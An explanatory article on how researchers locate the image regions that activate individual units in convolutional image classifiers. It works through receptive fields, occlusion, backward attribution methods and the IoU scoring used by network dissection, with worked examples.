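# Object Detectors and Concept Units in Image Classification Networks: Finding the Image Regions That Activate a Unit

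## What is a unit in an image classifier, and what does it mean for one to activate?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and gives a score to every label on a fixed list, such as "kitchen" or "tabby cat". In the years after 2012, the leading classifiers were convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through a stack of layers, each turning one set of number grids into another. A unit is a single learned pattern-matcher in one of those layers. Many units respond to patterns that have no everyday name, but some respond mostly to lamps, trees or dog heads, even in networks whose training labels did not include them. Researchers have studied which parts of an image activate these units, what to call the units, and whether the classifier depends on them.

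### From pixels to an activation map

A colour photograph enters the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. The first layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of weights, often 3 by 3, that slide across the image. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. The sum becomes one entry in a new grid. This operation is called a convolution. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) works through it for different combinations of sizes.

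Take a patch of 4 by 4 pixels from a grey image, where higher numbers mean brighter pixels, and a filter with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right:

```
patch         filter        sums       after ReLU    after pooling

0 2 9 1      -1  0  1      27  -3        27  0            27
0 2 9 1      -1  0  1      20  -3        20  0
0 2 9 1      -1  0  1
0 2 2 1
```

The filter fits into the patch in four places. At the top left, each of its three rows gives (−1 × 0) + (0 × 2) + (1 × 9) = 9, and the sum is 27. One step to the right, each row gives (−1 × 2) + (0 × 9) + (1 × 1) = −1, and the sum is −3. One row down, the two sums are 20 and −3. The patch contains a bright vertical stripe, and the filter gives a large number at the stripe's left edge, where dark turns to bright. One step to the right, the result is slightly negative because the right-hand column is slightly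 darker than the left.

Two simpler operations follow. The first, ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), replaces every negative number with zero; as a formula it is max(0, x). After it, the grid records how strongly the filter's pattern is present and ignores places where the pattern is reversed. The second is max pooling, which cuts the grid into blocks of 2 by 2 and keeps only the largest number in each, here 27. Pooling halves the height and the width. It also throws away some information about position, since the 27 would have survived from any corner of its block. (Real networks add a learned constant, the bias, to each sum before the ReLU, and they do not pool after every layer.)

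Applying one filter across a whole image produces a grid of values called the unit's activation map for that image. Each value is the unit's activation at that position. A layer with 64 filters produces 64 maps, and the next layer takes all of them as input. Each filter in that next layer has a separate 3-by-3 set of weights for each map, 576 weights in total, and the network adds the results together. By combining maps, later units can respond to more than edges. A unit that weights a map of horizontal edges and a map of vertical edges in the right places will respond to corners, and a unit several layers further up can respond to an arrangement of many such pieces.

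In research on what single units respond to, a unit is usually one channel of a convolutional layer, meaning one filter applied at every position. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) uses this definition and compares a unit to a group of brain cells that all respond to a line of the same slant, each in a different part of the visual field. Some papers call the same thing a "neuron", "filter" or "feature map", while others count every position as a separate neuron. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton) counts every position, so it reports 650,000 neurons for a network that has only 1,376 convolutional filters.

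Activation is a matter of degree, and after the ReLU a unit may have small positive values over much of an ordinary photograph. When researchers write that a unit activates on something, they mean that its value there is high for that unit, above a threshold they chose. Each unit needs its own threshold because training may leave one unit with typical values around 2 and its neighbour with values around 20. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), for example, sets each unit's threshold at the level that its activation exceeds at only 1 percent of positions, counted over a large set of images.

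### Two networks, and why their maps grow coarser

Much of the evidence about units comes from two networks that are old by the standards of 2026. The older is AlexNet, a network with five convolutional layers built by Krizhevsky and his colleagues. It won the 2012 round of an annual image-recognition contest, where its top five guesses missed the correct label for 15.3 percent of test images, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Its first layer has 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels. *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, prints all 96, and they are easy to recognise as edges and stripes at various angles and blobs of contrasting colour. The fifth layer has 256 units, each with a 13 by 13 map. Its weights can't be interpreted by looking at them, because they apply to other units' maps rather than to pixels.

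VGG-16 takes its name from the Visual Geometry Group at Oxford, where Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, designed it. It has 13 convolutional layers, all with 3-by-3 filters. A border of zeros around each map lets the filter reach the edges, so convolution leaves the size of the map unchanged and only pooling shrinks it. The layers fall into five groups with a pooling step after each. For an input of 224 by 224 pixels the groups look like this:

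| Group | Convolutional layers | Units per layer | Map size | Pixels between neighbouring entries | Theoretical receptive field at the end of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 64 | 224 × 224 | 1 | 5 × 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 128 | 112 × 112 | 2 | 14 × 14 |
| 3 | 3 | 256 | 56 × 56 | 4 | 40 × 40 |
| 4 | 3 | 512 | 28 × 28 | 8 | 92 × 92 |
| 5 | 3 | 512 | 14 × 14 | 16 | 196 × 196 |

Four halvings reduce the map from 224 to 14 entries per side, so neighbouring entries in the last group are 16 pixels apart in the photograph, and a lamp 30 pixels wide spans about two of them. The designers accepted less precise positions in exchange for more kinds of pattern (512 units instead of 64) and some tolerance to small shifts, since moving an object by a few pixels often changes the pooled maps very little.

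The last column of the table gives the theoretical receptive field, the patch of the input image that can affect a unit at one position. An entry in the first layer depends on 3 by 3 pixels. An entry in the second depends on 3 by 3 entries of the first, which cover 5 by 5 pixels. Each further 3-by-3 layer widens the patch by twice the spacing between entries, measured in input pixels, and each pooling step widens it by that spacing. The spacing doubles with every pooling step, so the patch grows slowly at first and then much faster. By the end of the fifth group, an entry can depend on a patch 196 pixels wide, most of the width of the photograph.

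"Can depend" is the operative phrase. Pixels near the rim of the patch usually have little influence, and Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that the region with real influence fills only a fraction of the theoretical one. (Simonyan and Zisserman had used the same phrase, "effective receptive field", for the theoretical patch, which is an easy way to get confused.)

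After the final pooling step, both networks have three fully connected layers, in which each unit's output depends on every unit at every position below. The last layer has one output for each label, and the softmax function turns these outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. A unit in a fully connected layer produces a single number for the whole image rather than a map, so its output cannot be laid over the photograph to show where a response came from. Work on image regions therefore concentrates on the convolutional layers, mostly the last few.

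### Two kinds of training data

The network learns its filters during training. Training starts from random weights, runs labelled photographs through the network and repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly to raise the probability of the correct label. AlexNet has 60 million such weights. The labels are the only guidance the network gets, so it matters a good deal what they name.

ImageNet is a collection of images labeled with the names of objects. Most classifiers use the version from the contest that AlexNet won, which has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). For the classification task, each image has one label and no indication of where the object is. Some classes are more specific than others. For example, from 2012 onwards, 120 of them are breeds of dog.

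Places is a collection of photographs labelled by scene, such as "kitchen", "coast" or "ski resort". Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2016), in *Places*, drew its categories from a list of environments that a person could be in, including closets and showers. They paid online workers to check whether each downloaded photograph fitted its category. Two subsets appear often in the literature. Places205 has about 2.4 million training images in 205 classes, and Places365 has 1.8 million in 365. A photograph of a bedroom has only the label "bedroom", even if it also shows pillows, curtains and lamps.

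A network's architecture does not fix what it classifies, so researchers can train the same design on either collection and compare the resulting units. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) trained one copy of AlexNet from scratch on ImageNet and another on Places205. The ImageNet copy labeled 57.4 percent of test images correctly, and the Places205 copy 50.0 percent.

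### Where a unit responds, and what it responds to

Suppose a scene classifier processes a photograph of a bedroom, and the activation map of a unit in its last convolutional layer has its highest value at the entry that corresponds to a bedside lamp. The map shows where in this image the unit responds, but only roughly, because the entries are spaced 16 pixels apart and the receptive field is wide. Finding this location requires only the one photograph.

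A high value on one photograph does not show what the unit responds to. The lamp is also a bright patch, a shape with sloping sides, an object on a small table and something beside a bed, and any of these might account for the high value. To choose among them, a researcher has to look at many images. If the unit's value is high for lamps in restaurants and offices, and low for white pillows, sunlit windows and bedside tables without lamps, "lamp" is a reasonable name for it. The name can still be wrong, because the unit may also activate on other things or fail to activate on many lamps.

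Such a name stands for a concept, which is a visual category that people can name and mark in images, such as an object, a part of an object, a material, a texture or a colour. The answer to what a unit responds to depends on the concepts the researcher has available, whereas computing the unit's activation map requires no concepts. Bau and his co-authors draw a related distinction in their 2020 paper between methods that find where in an image the evidence for a classifier's decision lies and their own method, network dissection, which tries to identify what the units inside the classifier respond to. Network dissection must first find where a unit activates, though, because it names the unit by using intersection over union to measure how far the regions that activate it overlap with regions that show a known concept.

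### Why a lamp unit is surprising

In an AlexNet trained on Places205, Zhou and colleagues found six units in the last convolutional layer that respond to lamps, each to a particular type. They identified these units by showing online workers the images that activated each one most and asking what the images had in common. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) identify unit 13 in the scene classifier as a table lamp detector. The 2020 paper reports units for trees and airplanes in a VGG-16 trained on Places365, which, like Places205, has labels only for scenes.

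Detecting lamps helps a scene classifier raise the probability of the right label, because a lamp is evidence for a bedroom or a hotel room and against a coast. That does not explain why the evidence takes the form of a unit that people can name. No training image had a lamp outlined or labelled. The training objective depends only on the final probabilities, not on what any single unit represents, and such networks are, in the words of the 2017 paper, "not constrained to decompose problems in any interpretable way". A classifier could recognise bedrooms from overall layout, the mixture of textures, or fragments of objects that have no name. Even if it did use lamps, the later layers could use a lamp signal spread over fifty units about as well as one concentrated in six.

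The same discovery would mean less in a network trained on ImageNet. Its labels include 120 dog breeds, so a unit that responds to dogs is close to what the network was trained to produce. Zhou and his co-authors had another reason to prefer scenes. Nobody knows in advance which parts of an object are useful for recognizing it. Eyes, nose and mouth are the named parts of a face, but recognition might rely on quite different ones. Scenes divide more naturally into parts, such as beds, walls and lamps, so a researcher who finds those parts inside a scene classifier is less likely to be reading meaning into an arbitrary pattern. However, Gale and colleagues tested units of this kind and concluded that they respond to too many other things, and miss too many examples of their own object, to count as object detectors.

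## How do we find the image region that activates a unit?

An activation map shows only roughly which part of a photograph activates a unit. To locate that part more precisely, researchers can enlarge the map to the size of the photograph, cover parts of the photograph and record how the unit's value changes, or trace back from the unit through the layers to the pixels. These methods measure different things and sometimes identify different pixels.

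### Enlarging the activation map

The last convolutional layers of VGG-16 have maps of 14 by 14 entries, so 196 values have to cover the 50,176 pixels of the photograph. Bilinear interpolation fills the gaps by giving each pixel an average of the four entries around it, with more weight on the closer ones. Let a and b be the two entries above the pixel (left and right), and c and d the two below it. If the pixel lies a fraction u of the way across and v of the way down, its value is:

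```
(1 − u)(1 − v)a + u(1 − v)b + (1 − u)v c + uv d
```

The pixels whose values exceed a chosen threshold make up the unit's activation region. Here is a map of 4 by 4 entries, enlarged by adding only one point between each pair of neighbours:

```
map           enlarged map                        above 4.5

0 0 0 0       0   0    0   0    0   0    0        . . . . . . .
0 2 6 0       0   0.5  1   2    3   1.5  0        . . . . . . .
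0 4 8 2       0   1    2   4    6   3    0        . . . . # . .
0 0 2 0       0   1.5  3   5    7   4    1        . . . # # . .
              0   2    4   6    8   5    2        . . . # # # .
              0   1    2   3.5  5   3    1        . . . . # . .
              0   0    0   1    2   1    0        . . . . . . .
```

The 5 in the middle of the fourth row, for instance, is the average of 2, 6, 4 and 8. Two entries of the original map exceed 4.5, compared with seven points of the enlarged map. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 would expand the region to fifteen points, so its size depends heavily on the threshold the researcher chooses.

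In network dissection, Bau and colleagues find the image region that activates a unit from the unit's activation map. They place each entry of the map at the centre of its receptive field, interpolate between the entries, and then apply the unit's own threshold. This takes little compute because a single forward pass produces the maps of every unit in the network.

Interpolation adds no information. The region's smooth edge comes from the averaging and does not follow the outline of the lamp. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, object that the result is blurred and "lacks precision".

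More basically, an entry may not belong to the pixels beneath it at all. The main reason to think it does is that convolution treats every position alike, so if the lamp moves 16 pixels to the right, the response moves one entry to the right. But the same would be true of a unit that always peaked 40 pixels to the left of the lamp. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that nothing guarantees that map positions and pixels match exactly. Its example is DeepLab, a network for dividing images into regions, where maps computed from the last layers can show a checkerboard pattern even if the object is in one place.

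An activation region also doesn't show that the classifier uses what is inside it. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a variant of VGG-16 in which the bottom 54 rows of pixels, about a quarter of the photograph, could not affect the classification. They created this blind strip by setting to zero all the weights that connect the lower 9 of the 14 rows of the last maps to the layers above. The network still had the right label among its top five predictions for 87 percent of images.

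They then applied Grad-CAM, a popular method that multiplies each of a layer's activation maps by one number, which reflects the unit's influence on the chosen class, and adds up the results. Grad-CAM highlighted objects in the blind strip. The units there activate as usual, and because one multiplier applies to the whole map, the method can't exclude the rows that don't affect the classification.

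### Covering parts of the photograph

Covering part of a photograph gives more direct evidence of what causes a unit to activate, because the researcher changes the input and measures the effect. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across test photographs and recorded the total activation of one unit in the last convolutional layer. In a photograph of a Pomeranian, the total fell when the square covered the dog's face.

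Zhou and colleagues turned this into a measurement of how large an area a unit responds to. Their procedure for one unit has four steps:

1. Run about 200,000 images through the network and keep the ones that give the unit its highest values.
2. Make about 5,000 copies of each image, each with an 11-by-11 patch of random pixels in a different place. The patch moves 3 pixels at a time, so an image 224 pixels wide has room for 72 positions in each direction.
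3. Run all the copies through the network and record how much the unit's activation changes compared with the original. Plotting the changes by patch position gives a "discrepancy map" for that image.
4. Shift each discrepancy map so that the position of the unit's peak is at the centre, then average the maps.

The average is the unit's empirical receptive field, the area that measurably affects it. Zhou and colleagues treated each field as a square and reported its side in pixels. In this table, pool5 means the fifth convolutional layer after its pooling step:

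| Layer | Theoretical | Measured, trained on Places205 | Measured, trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 ± 1.6 | 17.9 ± 1.6 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 ± 5.9 | 36.7 ± 5.4 |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 ± 10.6 | 51.1 ± 9.9 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 ± 13.7 | 60.4 ± 16.0 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 ± 20.0 | 70.3 ± 21.6 |

In the first layer, the measured receptive field is almost as wide as the theoretical one. By pool5 it is 37 percent as wide, so it covers about 14 percent of the area. The measured sizes in the two networks differ by less than two pixels at every layer, although one network was trained on scenes and the other on objects. This suggests that the architecture affects the size more than the training images do.

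Luo and colleagues explain the gap by counting routes through the network. If three layers of filters, each three entries wide, are applied to a single row of pixels, an entry in the top layer can depend on seven pixels. The number of routes from each pixel to that entry is 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so the central pixel has 49 routes and a corner pixel has one. If all the weights are equal, a pixel's influence is proportional to its number of routes.

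As layers are added, the curve approaches a bell shape. Its width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical field grows in proportion to the number of layers, so the share of the field with real influence shrinks. The width also depends on the weights. In a network that Luo and colleagues trained to label street scenes pixel by pixel, the theoretical field was 505 pixels wide, while the measured field was about 100 pixels wide before training and 150 after.

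The gap matters because the theoretical field covers most of the photograph. If a pool5 entry depended equally on everything in a 195-pixel field, its position would barely narrow down which part of the image caused its value. With a 72-pixel field, it is much more reasonable to enlarge the map and read off a location. But that field is still wide compared with the objects, since it can hold a bedside lamp 30 pixels wide, the table under it and a corner of the bed.

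The 72 pixels are also an average over units and images. The field fades gradually, so its measured width depends on the cut-off. Luo and colleagues count a pixel as inside the field if its influence is at least 4.55 percent of the central pixel's. They also measure influence by derivatives rather than patches, so their widths are not directly comparable with those of Zhou and colleagues.

Occlusion also has weaknesses. The patch adds edges and colours to the picture, and the unit may respond to them. If either of two features is enough to activate the unit, covering one may barely change the activation, so both will look unimportant. The procedure is also slow because each photograph needs thousands of forward passes and each unit has a different set of top photographs.

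### Working backwards from the unit

Backward methods need only one pass up through the network and one pass down. The simplest computes a gradient, which measures, for each pixel, how much the unit's value would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter. A researcher computes it for one position of one unit by putting a 1 at that position and a 0 everywhere else in the layer, then running the same backward computation that training uses. The gradient does not measure how much of the unit's present value comes from each pixel.

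Zeiler and Fergus introduced deconvolution to reconstruct the pattern that activated a unit. The method sets every other activation in the unit's layer to zero, then works back through the layers one at a time. At a pooling step, it puts each value back where the maximum had been, using positions recorded during the forward pass (the "switches"). It then replaces negative values with zero and applies the layer's filters, flipped vertically and horizontally. The final output looks like a fragment of the photograph. For one unit in the fifth layer, the nine image patches that activated it most had little in common, but their reconstructions all showed the grass in the background.

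According to *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), deconvolution is the same computation as the gradient except at the ReLU, the step that removes negative values. The gradient passes a signal back only where the ReLU's input was positive on the way up. Deconvolution ignores that and passes back whatever signal is positive on the way down. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced a third variant, guided backpropagation, which requires both to be positive. Four cases show the difference:

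| Input to the ReLU on the way up | Signal arriving on the way down | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| −2 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | −7 | −7 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the ReLU output zero in the forward pass, so this path contributed nothing to the unit's value. Deconvolution still passes a signal back through it.

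Deconvolution depends heavily on the pooling switches because they are the only part of the backward pass that differs from one photograph to another. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) points out that deconvolution can't produce an image-specific map in a network without pooling. *Striving for Simplicity* studied such a network and found that deconvolution didn't produce recognisable structure for the higher layers, while guided backpropagation produced sharp pictures.

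However, sharp pictures can be misleading. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that in a small network with random weights and enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input photograph, whichever output it starts from. Such a network has learned nothing, so a clear picture is not evidence of what a network has learned. They also tested a trained VGG-16 on a photograph of a tabby cat. Switching to a randomly chosen class barely changed the maps from deconvolution and guided backpropagation, but it greatly changed the gradient maps, which were noisy.

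Nie and colleagues started from class scores, so their result applies only partly to hidden units. A hidden unit has a limited receptive field, and a map that merely copied the photograph inside that field would still be in roughly the right place. This is consistent with a check by Zeiler and Fergus, in which a unit's activation fell sharply when the grey square covered the area shown in its reconstruction. The check supports the location but does not show that the unit responds to the eyes and whiskers visible in a reconstruction. The grass example does suggest some selection, since a plain copy of those patches would have included the objects in front.

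### Dividing up the unit's value

Relevance propagation starts with the unit's actual value and divides it among the inputs that produced it. Suppose a unit has two inputs, 2 and 4, with weights 3 and 1. The inputs contribute 2 × 3 = 6 and 4 × 1 = 4, which add up to 10, so the first gets a relevance of 6 and the second gets 4. (The gradient for the same inputs would be 3 and 1.) In general, if input i has the value aᵢ and its weight into unit j is wᵢⱼ, its share of the relevance Rⱼ is:

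```
aᵢ wᵢⱼ / (sum of all such products for unit j) × Rⱼ
```

An input's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from all the units above it, and the same rule then divides that relevance among the inputs one layer down. In this basic version, the total stays the same at each step, so the relevance of all the pixels adds up to the unit's value. Inputs that lowered the unit's value get negative relevance.

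Achtibat and colleagues' concept relevance propagation restricts this flow to selected units. If the process starts from the unit's own activation map, with every other unit in the layer set to zero, the resulting map shows which pixels account for the activation. If it starts from a class score and keeps only the relevance that passes through the unit, the map shows where the unit contributes to that label. The two maps can differ greatly. Achtibat and colleagues examined four units that respond to buttons and keys, and found that their activation maps for any one photograph were partly alike. For a remote control, though, two units that respond to round buttons supported the correct label, one that responds to keyboard layouts counted against it, and the last had hardly any effect.

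To make the evidence easier to read, they crop each top photograph to the receptive field of the unit's most active position, compute the relevance map for the crop, smooth it, and black out the parts of the crop where the map is below 40 percent of its maximum. One unit's top photographs include a bird with a bright red dot on its head and a drilling machine giving off a blue spark, but the relevance maps mark the stripes on the bird's breast and the hair-like sparks beside the machine. In a footnote, they say that the dot and the spark had distracted them too. Another unit's top photographs include a field of flowers, which activated the unit because of some orange-red pots near one corner.

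Because relevance scores are additive, a researcher can also total them for each image region. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) does this for units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 on photographs of cats and dogs. It compares the ten units that carry the most relevance from the animal's head with the ten that carry the most from its body. Typically, three units appear on both lists, and a single unit can draw on both head and body, which an activation map with one peak would not show.

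### One response, several answers

The edge filter described earlier, with −1, 0 and 1 in its three columns, is small enough that we can compare the methods on it by hand. Its highest value, 27, came from a patch whose three columns of pixels had the values 0, 2 and 9.

| Method | Left column (0) | Middle column (2) | Right column (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation map: where the 27 sits | | 27 | |
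| Cover the column with black (0): fall in the unit's value | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| Cover the column with grey (5): fall in the unit's value | 15 | 0 | 12 |
| Gradient for each pixel | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Relevance of the column | 0 | 0 | 27 |

The activation map places the response on the middle column, which has no effect because its weight is zero. Relevance attributes the whole response to the bright column on the right. The gradient gives the left column the same weight as the right but with the opposite sign, since brightening the left column would weaken the edge. Occlusion gives two different results depending on the patch's colour, and with a grey patch the dark column seems to matter more than the bright one.

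These answers are all correct, but they measure different things. The entry's position shows where the filter was centred. Relevance shows which pixels contributed to the value, and the gradient shows which small changes would alter it. An edge needs both a dark side and a bright side, yet the dark side receives no relevance because pixels with a value of zero add nothing to the sum.

In this example the peak is only one pixel away from its cause. The distance can grow with more layers, because each one can respond to something off-centre. In a convolutional network, the receptive field limits this distance.

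### How faithful are the maps?

The usual test of an importance map is insertion, which starts from a blank image and adds pieces of the photograph, beginning with those the map ranks as most important. The faster the unit's activation recovers, the better the map has identified the pieces that cause it. Deletion starts from the full photograph and removes the most important pieces first.

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, used insertion to compare activation maps with backward methods. They tested features from a vision transformer, not convolutional units. A vision transformer splits the image into patches and can use information from every patch when processing each one. The features were found by a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a layer's values through a larger set of features, few of them active at once. Adding patches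 in the order given by a backward method restored a feature's activation much better than adding the most active patches first. A version of relevance propagation adapted to transformers did better than plain gradients and two other methods. Even for features whose activity was in the expected place, the backward maps did slightly better than the activation maps.

One feature, which Han and colleagues call "Despair", is most active on a patch of background floor, so someone who judged it by that patch would label it "floor". The relevance map instead highlights spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and the feature activates only when the pills appear together with a frowning face. Han and colleagues checked the first 100 features of each layer by hand for such mismatches. They found few before layer 9, but about 14 percent of the features they checked at layer 22 had one, though they concede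 that these judgements are subjective.

The result also depends on what the map is made to explain. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) tested nine ways of estimating how strongly each part of a transformer's input counts as evidence for a concept, meaning a direction in a layer's values. A map can explain either how well the image matches the general direction for the concept or the patches in that image that match it most strongly. For a vision-language version of Llama, the second kind of map agreed with the marked regions at least as well as the first under all nine methods, and did better on insertion and deletion. This is a reason to start a backward pass from a unit's strongest responses in the photograph being studied.

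A map that passes these tests still only describes selected examples. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies the method of Achtibat and colleagues to networks that take DNA sequences as input. It treats its maps as descriptive, does not claim to control their error rate, and sets further conditions for concluding that a pattern in a map causes the response.

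The location error should be smaller for convolutional units than for the "Despair" feature, because nothing outside a unit's receptive field can affect it. Zhou and colleagues centred each discrepancy map on the unit's peak before averaging, so a measured field 72 pixels wide means that most of the cause usually lies within about 36 pixels of the peak. An error of that size hardly matters for a tree or a bed that fills half the photograph, but it is enough to put the activation region entirely beside a lamp 30 pixels wide. A method that scores units by overlap would then count a miss for a unit that does respond to lamps.

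## How does network dissection decide which concept a unit matches?

Network dissection scores a unit against every concept in a large set of marked images and labels the unit with the concept that has the highest overlap score. Before 2017, researchers relied on people to name what pictures had in common.

### Asking people to name the pattern

In their 2014 study of AlexNet, Zhou and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. For each unit, a worker saw the 60 images that activated it most, with the activation region picked out in each, and did three things:

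1. Write a word or phrase for what the regions had in common, such as "car", "blue" or "vertical lines".
2. Mark the images that did not fit.
3. Put the phrase into one of six groups: simple elements and colours, materials and textures, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes.

Workers could use any words they liked, because a fixed list might have hidden something interesting. To catch careless answers, Zhou and colleagues added three images with strongly negative scores for the unit. Workers had to mark all three as exceptions before they could submit the task.

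A unit's precision was the share of images that fitted the phrase. If 48 of 60 images fitted, the precision was 80 percent. About 60 percent of the units in each layer had a precision above 75 percent, and the comparison of the six groups across layers used only those units.

This precision describes only a unit's strongest responses. It does not show which lamps failed to activate a lamp unit, or what the unit does at more moderate values. The number of human judgements also grows with the number of units. A last convolutional layer with 2,048 units, as in some versions of the later network ResNet, would need more than 120,000 judgements, even with only one worker per unit. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of network dissection, gives this as the reason for automating the process.

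### A data set of marked concepts

Automation requires images in which the concepts are already marked. Bau and colleagues assembled 63,305 of them in 2017 and called the collection Broden, for "broadly and densely labeled". Its 1,197 concepts come mostly from five older data sets:

| Category | Concepts | Source | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 468 | ADE | 38 |
| Objects | 584 | ADE, Pascal-Context | 491 |
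| Parts | 234 | ADE, Pascal-Part | 854 |
| Materials | 32 | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 |
| Textures | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset | 140 |
| Colours | 11 | Computed from the pixels | 59,250 |

(The rows add up to 1,376, probably because some words count in two categories. A door, for instance, can be an object in a room or a part of a car.)

Objects, parts and materials are outlined in the data, and a program labels every pixel with one of eleven colour names. *Net2Vec* (2018), which uses the same data, counts 682 concepts labelled pixel by pixel. Scene and texture labels cover the whole image, so a unit scores high for "kitchen" only if the regions that activate it fill most of the area of the kitchen photographs.

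One pixel can have several labels in Broden. For example, a black pixel labelled "left front cat leg" in Pascal-Part has the Broden labels "cat", "leg" and "black". Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, ignored words for position such as "left", excluded 29 synonyms that were too general (such as "machine" for "car") and dropped any label with fewer than 10 images.

### From activations to a label

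The method treats each unit as if it were a segmentation model, meaning a program that decides for every pixel whether it belongs to a concept. The 2017 version works as follows:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the activation map Aₖ(x) of each unit k for each image x.
2. For each unit, find the threshold Tₖ that its activation exceeds at 0.5 percent of positions, counted over all the images. As a formula, P(aₖ > Tₖ) = 0.005.
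3. Enlarge each map by bilinear interpolation and apply the threshold Tₖ. The resulting activation region is the unit's mask Mₖ(x).
4. Compare the masks with the pixels L꜀(x) that have the label c, for every concept c, and compute the intersection over union (IoU).
5. Give the unit the label with the highest IoU. If that IoU is above 0.04, count the unit as a detector of the concept.

The formula in step 4 is:

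```
             sum over images of |Mₖ(x) ∩ L꜀(x)|
IoU(k, c) = ------------------------------------
             sum over images of |Mₖ(x) ∪ L꜀(x)|
```

The vertical bars mean "number of pixels in". The top of the fraction is the number of pixels in both the mask and the concept, and the bottom is the number in at least one of them.

The threshold in step 2 is strict. A map in AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 169 entries, so 0.5 percent is, on average, less than one entry per photograph. High values tend to cluster, so a unit has no activation region in many photographs and a large one in a few.

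The formula adds up the pixels from all the images before dividing, instead of averaging one score per image. Suppose a unit's mask perfectly matches a 100-pixel lamp in one photograph but completely misses a 900-pixel lamp in another. The average of the two scores would be 50 percent, but the formula gives 100 / 1,000, or 10 percent. So large examples of a concept count for more than small ones. A photograph in which the unit activates without a lamp also lowers the score, because the unit's mask adds to the denominator.

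Bau and colleagues describe a whole layer by counting its unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts that its units match. A layer with six lamp units and two tree units has eight detectors but only two unique ones. Zhou and colleagues concede in the longer account that this count may favour large networks, because they have more units that could match a concept.

### What a score of 6 percent means

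Take a unit whose masks contain 5,000 pixels in total, and a concept that covers 20,000 pixels in the same images. If 1,500 pixels are in both, then:

```
union      = 5,000 + 20,000 − 1,500 = 23,500
IoU        = 1,500 / 23,500         = 6.4%
precision  = 1,500 / 5,000          = 30%
hit rate   = 1,500 / 20,000         = 7.5%
```

This unit passes the cut-off of 0.04, even though 70 percent of its mask lies outside the concept and the mask covers less than 8 percent of the concept's pixels. It would still pass with an overlap of 962 pixels, which would give a precision of 19 percent and a hit rate of 5 percent.

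IoU combines the two kinds of error into one number:

```
1 / IoU = 1 / precision + 1 / hit rate − 1
```

IoU therefore can never be higher than the lower of precision and the hit rate. In the example, the hit rate limits the score. Even if all 5,000 pixels of the mask were inside the concept, which would raise precision to 100 percent, the IoU would reach only 25 percent.

The advantage of combining them is that the score penalises labels that are too broad as well as labels that are too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a unit that activates on all pets and nothing else. Precision alone can't separate "pet" from "animal", since everything that activates the unit is also an animal. Hit rate alone can't separate "pet" from "dog", since every dog activates the unit. Only "pet" has an IoU of 1. (Whether a high IoU makes a unit a detector in any stronger sense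 is a separate question.)

### A ceiling on the score

Because the threshold fixes how much of the data set a unit's masks cover, it also limits the score. Call the share of all pixels in the masks q, and let the concept cover a larger share p. The overlap can't be larger than the masks, so it is at most q. The union can't be smaller than the concept, so it is at least p. Therefore:

```
IoU ≤ q / p
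```

*Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, a short workshop paper on the method, describes the activation threshold as selecting 0.5 percent of the pixels in the data set, so q = 0.005. An IoU above 0.04 then requires p to be below 0.005 / 0.04 = 0.125. A concept that covers more than 12.5 percent of the pixels can't reach an IoU above 0.04, even if the unit activates only on that concept.

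This affects colours in particular. Eleven colour names cover every pixel, so the average colour covers 9 percent of pixels, and a unit's match with it can score at most 5.5 percent. The most common colours may be impossible for any unit to match. Large backgrounds such as sky or walls could have the same problem.

If the concept covers less than the masks do, the same reasoning gives IoU ≤ p / q. The table shows both limits, for the 0.5 percent threshold of 2017 and for the 1 percent threshold that Bau and colleagues adopted in 2020:

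| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU at 0.5% | Highest possible IoU at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 50% |
| 1% | 50% | 100% |
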